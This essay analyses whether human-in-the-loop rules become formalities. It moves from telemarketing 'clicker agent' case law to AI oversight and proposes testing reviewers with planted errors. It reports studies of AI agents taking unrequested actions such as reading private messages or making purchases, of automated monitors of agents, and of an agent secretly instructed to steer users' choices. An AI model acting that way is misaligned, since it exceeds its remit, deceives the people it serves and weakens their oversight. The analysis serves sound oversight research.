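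As users gain experience, they more often let agents act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instructions) to around 9%. Experienced users thus relied less on approving actions beforehand (Baum and Laux's "gate") and more on stopping the agent while it worked (their "switch").

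Anthropic interprets the interruptions as active monitoring, which is partly convincing. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, but the next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues likewise found that 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People who watch an agent to keep the work on course may catch some dangerous actions, but they are not mainly looking for them.

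Developers of agents have responded by taking most of the decisions away from users. OpenAI introduced its automated reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how it works with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed within a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval
- 713 went outside it, and the automated reviewer approved them
- 7 went outside it and the reviewer refused them. Codex found a safer method in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

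Without the automated reviewer, the user would have faced 720 requests. A person with 12 minutes could spend one second on each of them, or four minutes on each if there were only three. But nobody sees a dangerous action that the automated reviewer approves, and it missed almost a tenth of the cases in the test above.

Anthropic made a similar system the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live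 systems themselves.

### Where human review helped

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

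The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. Without them, all seven unrequested actions would have gone ahead.

Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes are debatable. Thirty of the 34 reviewers let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the reviewers blocked about 68% of the rest.

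A second group of 44 people had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and referred ten to them. The ten included all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. Automatically refusing all ten would have stopped every unrequested action but also blocked those three necessary ones. With people deciding, the assistant completed 96.9% of the necessary actions, but the reviewers also approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Whether human review improved the result therefore depends on whether a missed task is worse than an unwanted purchase or a breach of privacy.

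Review also improved when Worledge and colleagues gave reviewers of default judgments an AI assistant. The assistant checked each legal requirement separately and highlighted the lines in the court filings that supported its answer. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without it. On requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

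The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the court might not see the same gains. The study also compares people with and without a machine's help. It supports giving reviewers a good tool, but it doesn't show that a reviewer improves on what the tool would have decided alone.

Claude Code's users are also more demanding when the agent shows them a plan for a piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. A rejected plan was not necessarily bad, but users are clearly reading the plans.

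In all three settings, the reviewer could compare the machine's output with something definite. Yan's participants knew what they had asked the assistant to do, the law students could look at the highlighted lines, and the programmers knew what they wanted to build. Problems were also fairly common. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Eight seconds was often enough to review an action that the screen described in plain language, but it would not be enough for a 55-page court file.

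### Judging first and giving reasons

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen, and the record lets an auditor compare the two judgments later. They also suggest asking reviewers, at important moments, what their approval assumes or what evidence would change their minds. Requiring a reason only for disagreement makes agreeing with the machine less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for both.

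These measures have drawbacks. A reviewer who must reach an independent judgment saves little time by using the machine, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A required reason can also become a formality if reviewers paste the same sentence into every file. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging with an AI system they knew to be mostly right, and describes giving them meaningful assistance as "non-trivial".

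In Yan's experiment, a third group of 35 people decided beforehand in a different way. They set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

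Yan added more people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The comparison also tested general rules rather than judgments on each case. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer commits to much more than someone who chooses "ask". Participants in all three groups still said they felt highly in control, including those who had let most of the unrequested actions through.

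## Does the dialer record predict the fate of AI oversight rules?

The telephone cases suggest a general argument about how a person in an automated process comes to decide nothing:

1. A rule attaches a legal result to a human act.
2. A person can perform that act without judgment.
3. The regulated firm gains from volume, because it earns or saves more by handling more cases.
4. Enforcers can observe the act more easily than the judgment.

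Therefore, the act shrinks to the cheapest form that counts.

The argument also assumes that exercising judgment costs more than just performing the required act, which it usually does. At $15 an hour, a worker who clicks once every ten seconds costs about $420 for 10,000 calls. If the worker spent two minutes considering whether each person would want the call, the same 10,000 calls would cost $5,000.

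Even so, the pressure on firms does not make this outcome certain. A hospital that gains from volume may still keep careful reviewers because mistakes lead to lawsuits. Courts and regulators also decide which acts count as human oversight, so they can make minimal compliance more expensive.

### What the telephone record supports

The record strongly supports the claim that firms respond when a legal result depends on a human act. Hilton's lawyers said the company had switched to costlier equipment because of the law. A better test would be to remove the legal result and see whether the act disappears. *Duguid* came close to removing it for dialers that work from lists. If the claim is right, firms should then have begun dropping clicker agents, except where a state law such as Florida's gave them a reason to keep them. The lawsuits do not show whether they did.

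Equally good evidence shows that people can perform the required act without judgment. Courts accepted clicks from workers who, according to the plaintiffs, could not skip a number. Soundboard operators are a partial exception because their work took some judgment, but companies left them less time for it by giving each operator several calls at once.

The gain from volume is also clear from the scale on which Allied Interstate and Hilton used clicker agents.

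The record gives less support to the idea that human judgment disappears because enforcers can't see whether it is being used. In the clicker cases, judges learned a good deal about how little the workers decided and still ruled for the companies, because they thought the law required no more. Soundboards fit the idea better, since FTC staff first approved them without knowing how many calls each operator might handle.

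The difficulty of observing judgment may matter more when lawmakers and judges choose a test. A judge can easily establish whether someone clicked, but the justices in *Duguid* were unwilling to measure automation.

### Did the clicker agents evade anything?

The TCPA protects people from autodialed calls by requiring their consent. Congress did not require callers to think before dialing, so a company that paid people to click may have complied with the law as courts read it.

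This objection is largely right, but the argument doesn't depend on bad faith, since an honest manager also looks for the cheapest lawful way to run a call center. The objection does change what we can learn about AI from the cases. Customers lost the protection of consent because the click took the calls outside the rule, not because clicker agents failed at a task the law had set them. The closest parallel is therefore an AI law under which human involvement removes other protections, such as notice or a right to contest the decision. The cases are weaker evidence about a law that requires a reviewer to catch mistakes.

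Clicking may also have protected people by making calls slower and more expensive, which *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls a "friction" role. If speed causes the harm, even a thoughtless approval can help. The paper notes that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade.

How much requiring a click limits calling depends on what each call is worth. Suppose a sale brings a profit of $1,000 before calling costs, an automatic call costs one cent, and a click adds 4.2 cents. If one call in 50,000 leads to a sale, the average call brings in two cents, so the firm can profit only by calling automatically. If one call in 10,000 does, the average is ten cents and the firm can afford the clicks. The added cost therefore stops the least profitable calls first. It evidently did not stop Hilton, which might have called even more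 people without it.

Another objection is that lawsuits are a poor sample. Companies that obtained consent, or whose staff dialed by hand, were unlikely to appear in these cases. The cases can't show what share of human-in-the-loop requirements become formalities, only that it can happen on a large scale with the approval of courts. The practice wasn't confined to one company, since LiveVox sold its clicker system as a standard product. The sample may even leave out some of the worst conduct, because people who receive a call can't see how it was launched and most never sue.

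### Are AI rules different?

Unlike the autodialer definition, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight and states its purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, stresses that the overseer must be able to override the system, not merely be present. A court applying Article 14 would have grounds that the courts in the TCPA cases lacked for rejecting a clicker agent.

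This is the best reason to doubt that AI oversight will become a formality, as the click did. But an enforcer still has to find out whether oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways to do this. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs.

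The checklist is cheap, but an overseer could satisfy all three items without ever catching an error. Direct testing comes much closer to what Article 14 requires, but it takes expertise and money, and its results may not apply in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result. They warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", especially if a company can justify its arrangements afterwards. If regulators settle for checklists, the least a company must do to comply will be more than a click, but it may consist mostly of keeping training records.

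AI outputs are also harder to judge than a phone number. When a system produces a score, a reviewer can add information the system lacks, such as the person's circumstances. Relins and Birks argue that this division of labor breaks down when general-purpose AI writes the analysis itself. To verify an AI summary of a case, a police analyst must work through the evidence again, so the summary saves time only if the analyst checks less.

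Checking can be quicker than doing the work, as it was for the law students whose software showed them the relevant lines of court filings. But someone who looks only at the evidence the software selected may miss what it left out. This problem is worst for summaries, where an omission can matter as much as a false statement. Token review therefore matters more for AI summaries than it did for dialers, because the summaries need checking, while a clicker agent had almost nothing to judge and a more thoughtful one might have changed little.

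### The wider critique

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a broader case against human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policy documents, of which 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents are not a random sample, and 10 concern risk assessment tools that were already controversial.

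Green thinks all three approaches fail. The restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid with a token human, much as in the clicker cases. Green also argues that real discretion often doesn't help, because people are bad at telling when a machine is wrong. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges did override risk assessments, but often to detain defendants whom the software had recommended releasing. Explanations can make matters worse by increasing people's trust in a wrong recommendation. If Green is right, even a law that got people to exercise real judgment would often fail to improve decisions.

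Green also claims that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the scores' accuracy but relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence. If it can change one, the court was relying on a safeguard with little evidence that it works.

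Michigan's unemployment agency provides a test of both claims. Its software accused people of fraud without human involvement, and Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong. When a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. Human review may therefore have prevented many false accusations, although the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways. But an agency with a 44% error rate could still truthfully say that a person had checked every case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

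### Who takes the blame

A human can also protect a company by absorbing blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame fell on the people closest to it, who had limited control, while managers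 and designers received less.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective was disciplined. The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises the same concern about AI law generally, warning against "scapegoating" people for failures that the system's design put beyond their control.

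In the clicker cases, unlike these, customers sued the companies, not the workers. When a judge decided that the click counted, the company escaped liability and nobody else was liable, because the call did not count as autodialed. A token human can leave nobody responsible when human involvement exempts a company from a rule, but if the rule requires human involvement, that person is more likely to be held responsible. For example, a doctor who signs an insurer's denials could be blamed for a wrong one even if the insurer allowed only seconds for each file.

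The person may also face a penalty for disagreeing. Before prescribing certain drugs, doctors in many American states must consult software that scores the patient's risk. Its maker insists that doctors make the decision, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

### What defenders of oversight reply

Some defenders of oversight accept most of this evidence but blame poor design. Gaube and colleagues agree that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. But they argue that oversight need not mean one person checking each output. A radiologist might correct individual reports while someone else watches for a decline in the software's accuracy over several weeks, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

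Monitoring overall performance is a good way to oversee a system that makes many decisions. Checking every case takes twice as long when the number of cases doubles, but measuring an error rate does not. If about 5% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 will usually estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, whether the system made 20,000 decisions or a million. Reviewing the sample takes 80 hours at 12 minutes per decision. This would have quickly exposed the errors in Michigan's software, but it would not have helped people whose false accusations fell outside the sample unless the agency then stopped using the software and reopened old cases.

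Baum and Laux offer a more conceptual defense. They distinguish being in the loop from providing oversight, so the failure of token humans does not prove that oversight fails. But the distinction helps the public only if an enforcer can tell the two apart.

Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form their own view from people whose judgment depends on what the machine shows them. A reviewer who knows a case only through the software's summary is a poor independent check on the software, even with the same training and authority as a reviewer who forms their own view. A law could give both reviewers the same powers without addressing this difference.

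The evidence on whether people can oversee AI is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green calls the limits of better oversight an open empirical question, and Yan's later experiment suggests that people can catch many errors when the task is clear. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

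That pattern is a problem for oversight laws, because organizations tend to adopt software that outperforms their staff. But the severity of errors matters as well as average accuracy. A reviewer who introduces several trivial errors and prevents one wrongful arrest lowers average accuracy but may still be worth having.

Crootof and colleagues take no side for or against human involvement. They list nine roles a human might serve. Besides adding friction, a person might:

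- correct errors
- take over when the system fails
- give reasons for a decision
- respect the dignity of the person affected
- take responsibility
- show that something has been done
- keep a job
- help people use the system.

They suspect that many humans in the loop are there mainly to show that something has been done. Their list also explains why the two sides can talk past each other. A clicker agent adds a little friction but corrects no errors. A kind employee with no power to change a decision may still help a rejected applicant understand it. Whether either is a token depends on why lawmakers required a person, which they often leave unclear.

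### Where the comparison fits

| Rule | Fit with the clicker cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions, read literally | Close | Any human act takes the decision outside the rule |
| New York City's hiring law | Close | Employers judge for themselves how much weight the software has, and exempt ones publish nothing |
| GDPR Article 22 as regulators read it, and California's rules | Partial | A token act does not count, but outsiders cannot see what the reviewer did |
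| State laws requiring doctors to decide on insurance denials | Partial | The doctor must consider the patient's case, but a signature is easier to check than careful reading |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Poor | The duty applies whether or not a person makes the decision |
| Colorado's law from 2027 | Poor | Adding a person does not by itself exempt the system |

An American exemption for medical software falls between the close and partial cases. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Crootof and colleagues note that the developer only has to *intend* this, so the exemption still applies if a hospital's doctors accept every recommendation. Duke University's team worked with regulators to make sure the exemption covered Sepsis Watch,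 its system for warning of a dangerous reaction to infection. Unlike a clicker agent, a doctor has professional duties to the patient and may be sued for following bad advice, so the pressure toward a token review is weaker.

The abandoned-call rules are a better precedent for Article 14 than the click. Both require a firm to have somebody available, and neither lets the firm escape other rules by adding a person. A telemarketer could meet its duty by promptly connecting people to a representative who was no help. Article 14 requires more of the overseer but sets no time limit or error rate, so an AI company may be tempted to appoint a well-trained overseer who is responsible for too many systems to watch any of them.

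## Drafting a requirement that a token human cannot satisfy

A drafter can avoid some of these problems by regulating the harm and leaving human involvement out of the definition. Congress was worried about unwanted calls, but the TCPA restricts a kind of machine, so companies could keep calling once they changed how they dialed. If the law had required consent for every unsolicited business call to a mobile phone, Hilton would have had no reason to hire clicker agents.

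Such a rule may cover people its drafter didn't intend to regulate, like a plumber who phones a former customer about a boiler. An exception for anyone making fewer than 100 calls a day would spare the plumber, but a call center could then divide its calls among several companies. Decisions are harder to regulate this way, because rejecting a job applicant isn't harmful in itself and people disagree about which rejections are unfair. When lawmakers can't define the bad outcome, they tend to require a person who might recognize it.

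### Duty or exemption

Requiring companies to involve a human is usually safer than exempting companies that do, because the other protections still apply if the human is only a token. But a requirement makes companies pay for a person even where that person adds nothing.

In its recruitment findings, *Meaningful human involvement*, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Most of the employers it studied thought their software only supported decisions, but the ICO found evidence that the software was making them. In one case study, a manager concentrates on candidates whom the software marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager entered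 them. A drafter should therefore apply the test of meaningful involvement to each decision, because an average across all candidates could look adequate even if the red ones were barely reviewed.

Employers also have less reason to seek an exemption if it spares them fewer duties. But if every employer must notify rejected applicants and respond to them, those who do read each application have extra paperwork.

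### What the person must do

The law can define human involvement by whether a person is present, what that person has the power to do, or what they actually do. Presence is easy to check, but clicker agents met that requirement. A definition based on powers would exclude most clicker agents, but it would accept an insurer's doctor who has the authority to reject any denial but only about a second to read each one.

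The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes similar failures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Job advisers in Poland could override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had the power to stop wrong notices but worked to targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. A law that relies on people having the power to intervene should therefore also forbid such targets and protect those who use that power. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool, the EDPS asks whether operators can halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal".

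Under a performance test, the person must actually catch mistakes. Several recent proposals move toward such a test. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs direct evaluation. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment because ineffective oversight could make matters worse for the people affected. But someone has to measure the reviewer's performance, and Langer and colleagues point out that some questions, such as fairness, have no agreed answer to measure against. Standards that were in preparation when they wrote, including ISO/IEC 42105, may eventually help.

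The law should also require the person to assess the machine's result before it takes effect, not just to start the process, as the clicker agents did. The ICO does not count people who only helped design a system for scoring job applicants, because they act long before anyone applies. Waiting for a reviewer causes delay, but so does correcting mistakes afterwards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run did not end until 2.5 hours after that.

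Soundboard operators had real choices to make but too many calls, so the law should also limit cases per person. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift but does not suggest a number, which is sensible because some cases take much longer to review than others. However, a company that sets its own maximum will be tempted to set it high. The law could let the company assign more cases only while its reviewers keep catching enough errors.

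### Planting known errors

The US Transportation Security Administration already measures performance this way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images and recording how often they notice. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the tester knows but they do not. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, want AI companies to plant flaws in their agents' work and report the share that nobody catches. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people behind those monitors. The EDPS also recommends planting errors regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond.

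A tester can plant an error by taking a file whose correct outcome experts have independently established, then changing the software's recommendation or one fact behind it so that the recommendation is wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgments in science, similarly uses a verified reference and one known change. The tester mixes the altered files with real ones and removes them after the review so that no planted decision affects anyone.

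Some of the errors in the test should be hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even as they missed these defects. A test made up of obvious failures would overestimate how well people review, and asking them how confident they feel would not correct the overestimate.

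Suppose the reviewers at a benefits agency handle 1,000 decisions in a day, including 20 planted errors. They catch 12 of the errors, so their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. If the agency repeats the test for 20 days and the reviewers catch 240 of 400, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%.

The tester can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the reviewers correctly reverse 30 of the other 980 decisions that day. If they catch 60% of real errors too, the software made about 50 and they missed about 20. Across the one-day interval for the catch rate, the number missed would range from about 8 to about 48. The tester should also count correct decisions that the reviewers wrongly reverse, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted errors.

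This calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The agency can check this by auditing a sample of the 950 real decisions the reviewers approved. An independent expert decides a random 100 of them afresh, without seeing the software's answers. If two of the approved decisions are wrong, the estimate for all 950 is about 19 errors, close to the 20 estimated from the planted test. This estimate is also rough, with an interval of about 5 to 67. If repeated audits find many more errors than the planted tests predict, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

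Agencies can also learn from errors found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person had reviewed each defective output, the type of review, and how long the defect took to find.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The agency's reviewers reversed only about 3% of real decisions. A reviewer would have that override rate if they caught every error made by software that is wrong 3% of the time, or one in ten errors made by software that is wrong 30% of the time. Counting how many planted errors a reviewer catches can distinguish these cases, which the override rate alone can't do.

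The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but questions whether officers were using their own judgment. Such a high rate is a good reason to test the officers, but it can't replace testing them. A high override rate is no better as evidence, because people can also overrule a machine when it is right.

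### Pass marks and measuring periods

A minimum catch rate would raise the same questions as the 3% limit on abandoned calls about what to count and over what period. Suppose the law requires reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors, or 16 out of 20 in a daily test. A team whose true catch rate is 80% would pass on about 63% of days. A team that catches 60% would pass on about 5% of days, but if its employer tested it on 20 days and reported the best result, it would have a 65% chance of passing. The law should therefore apply the minimum to the combined results of every test over a fixed period, such as three months.

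Many companies use software to screen cases and show people only some of them. If the software sends reviewers half the planted errors and they catch 80% of those, the company has caught only 40% of the total. Pistillo and colleagues account for this by planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting those that get past both software and people.

Regulators could publish the results of human oversight tests instead of setting a minimum. The EDPS summarizes a proposal by Johann Laux to have institutions share such results and rotate overseers so that they do not become too close to the organizations they check. Publication avoids an arbitrary pass mark, but it does less to protect people whose cases go to a weak reviewer.

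### Records, proof and evasion

A company's records should show how its reviewers reached their decisions. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, recommends logging what reviewers did and what they considered. Kasneci and Kasneci want human operators to justify decisions in their own words. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. Such records can't prove that a reviewer thought about a case, but a two-second review of a 55-page file is strong evidence that the reviewer did not.

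The company holds these records, so it should have to prove that the human involvement was real, as the Dutch judges expected of Uber. The EDPS recommends presuming that a system is automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as practical advice, not legal interpretation, but a legislature could make it a rule. The main harm would be to companies that review carefully but keep poor records.

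To guard against evasion, a drafter would do better to ask whether people who never looked at the cases would have done just as well than to ask about motive. In its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority repeats the EU guideline against "fabricating human involvement". But Hilton's workers did click, so a clause about motive would revive the dispute over whether such an arrangement is evasion or compliance.

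Technology will still change faster than the statute. Florida changed one word of its law, but Congress has not amended its 1991 definition. Legislators could put the principle in the statute, expressly authorize a regulator to set workload limits and test methods, and require a review every three years. A later regulator might weaken the rules, so the statute should list the protections that regulators cannot remove.

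### One clause, improved three times

Suppose a law regulates automated actions, which include launching a call, replying to someone on a call and deciding an application. Its drafter begins with a weak exemption:

> This Act does not apply to an action in which a human is involved.

Consider how this would apply to a clicker agent, a soundboard operator running three calls, a reviewer who approves each file in two seconds, and a careful reviewer who reads every file but rarely disagrees with the software. All four are involved, so the Act would apply to none of their work. The drafter first adds powers and timing:

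> This Act does not apply to an action if a human with the training, information and authority to reject it approves it before it takes effect.

A clicker agent who sees only a name and number no longer qualifies. A company could respond by adding a "skip" button and a customer history that the agent has no time to read, so the drafter adds a second sentence:

> The human must assess the individual case, have enough time to do so, and handle no other case at the same time.

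The soundboard operator now fails, because an inspector can count the calls. The reviewer who approves in two seconds also breaks the rule, but her employer may have allowed her ten minutes per file and can say that she used them well. The drafter therefore adds a requirement of proof:

> The company must prove that it meets these conditions. It must regularly plant errors among the cases, have an independent auditor recheck a random sample of approvals, and report the results to the regulator. Human involvement does not count if someone who had not looked at the cases would do as well in these tests. A low rate of disagreement is not, by itself, evidence for or against the company.

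| Version | Clicker agent | Operator running three calls | Reviewer who approves in seconds | Careful reviewer who rarely disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any involvement | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Powers and timing added | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Assessment and workload added | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt, but hard to prove | Exempt |
| Testing and proof added | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if she catches enough planted errors |

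The careful reviewer could fail under the last version, since even careful people miss things. The law would then treat her decisions as automated. That seems right if lawmakers want her to prevent mistakes, but less so if they want a human to consider each applicant's case. To turn the exemption into a duty, the drafter could keep the conditions and begin with "A human must approve the action before it takes effect."

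### Cost, gaming and surveillance

At 12 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 decisions takes 200 hours, including four hours for the 20 planted errors. Rechecking 100 approvals, close to the 10% sample that the EDPS gives as an example, takes another 20 hours if the auditor works at the same speed. Testing therefore adds 24 hours to 196 hours of real review, or about 12%, not counting the work of preparing the planted files.

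A large agency can do this. A small employer that makes 20 decisions a month could not collect enough results to learn much. Langer and colleagues also warn that uncertainty about compliance already burdens small businesses most. The law could let such an employer have a second person decide some cases from scratch.

For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review each case independently. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%, for twice the labor. The real gain would be smaller because the same subtle errors tend to fool both. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to hiring, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of two overseers was responsible.

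Companies could game the tests by planting easy errors or warning their staff, so someone independent should choose the errors and the test days. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that even an honest test may overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Comparing reviewers given ordinary instructions with reviewers told to look for errors, much as *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends, would give some idea of how much suspicion affects the results.

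Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge individual performance. They suggest that missed errors could instead lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A law could also limit reports to team totals. But an employer barred from acting on one person's results would have to keep a reviewer who refuses to read the files, so some individual use seems unavoidable.

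### When nobody can do the task

Some oversight tasks are beyond any human reviewer. Companies install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted by the EDPS, called this "an impossible task". Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI agents interact. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what the companies' agents do. If a law required human approval of every action those agents take, reviewers would rubber-stamp them and the public would be falsely reassured.

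In such cases the drafter should openly drop the requirement for human review, and what replaces it should depend on why lawmakers wanted a person:

- **To catch errors**, they could require testing before use, automated checks, and regular human audits with the power to suspend the system. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an automated classifier caught far more than people did.
- **To give people a hearing**, they could let them appeal to someone who decides the case afresh. Many people never appeal, so this is a poor way to find errors.
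- **To hold somebody responsible**, they could make the company liable for wrong decisions whether or not a person approved them. Victims would still need enough information to know that they had a claim.
- **To slow the process down**, they could cap its volume or impose a waiting period, which would be more direct than paying people to click.

Audits of sampled decisions usually happen after the decisions have taken effect, as the EDPS points out, so an agency that relies on these audits should also reopen similar cases when it finds a mistake.

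People can still handle a small number of important decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones and verifying high-risk ones independently. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions that only humans may authorize, such as large training runs and internal deployments of AI systems. They would also measure how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals. In a trial they cite, participants whose AI agent had secret instructions to favor one option chose that option 86% of the time. A person with only a few decisions to make has time to study each proposal, but may need advice from someone who did not rely on the same AI system.

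If neither people nor automated checks can catch enough of a system's serious errors, the organization should not use it. The EDPS similarly says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should stay out of use until its operator has dealt with the risks.
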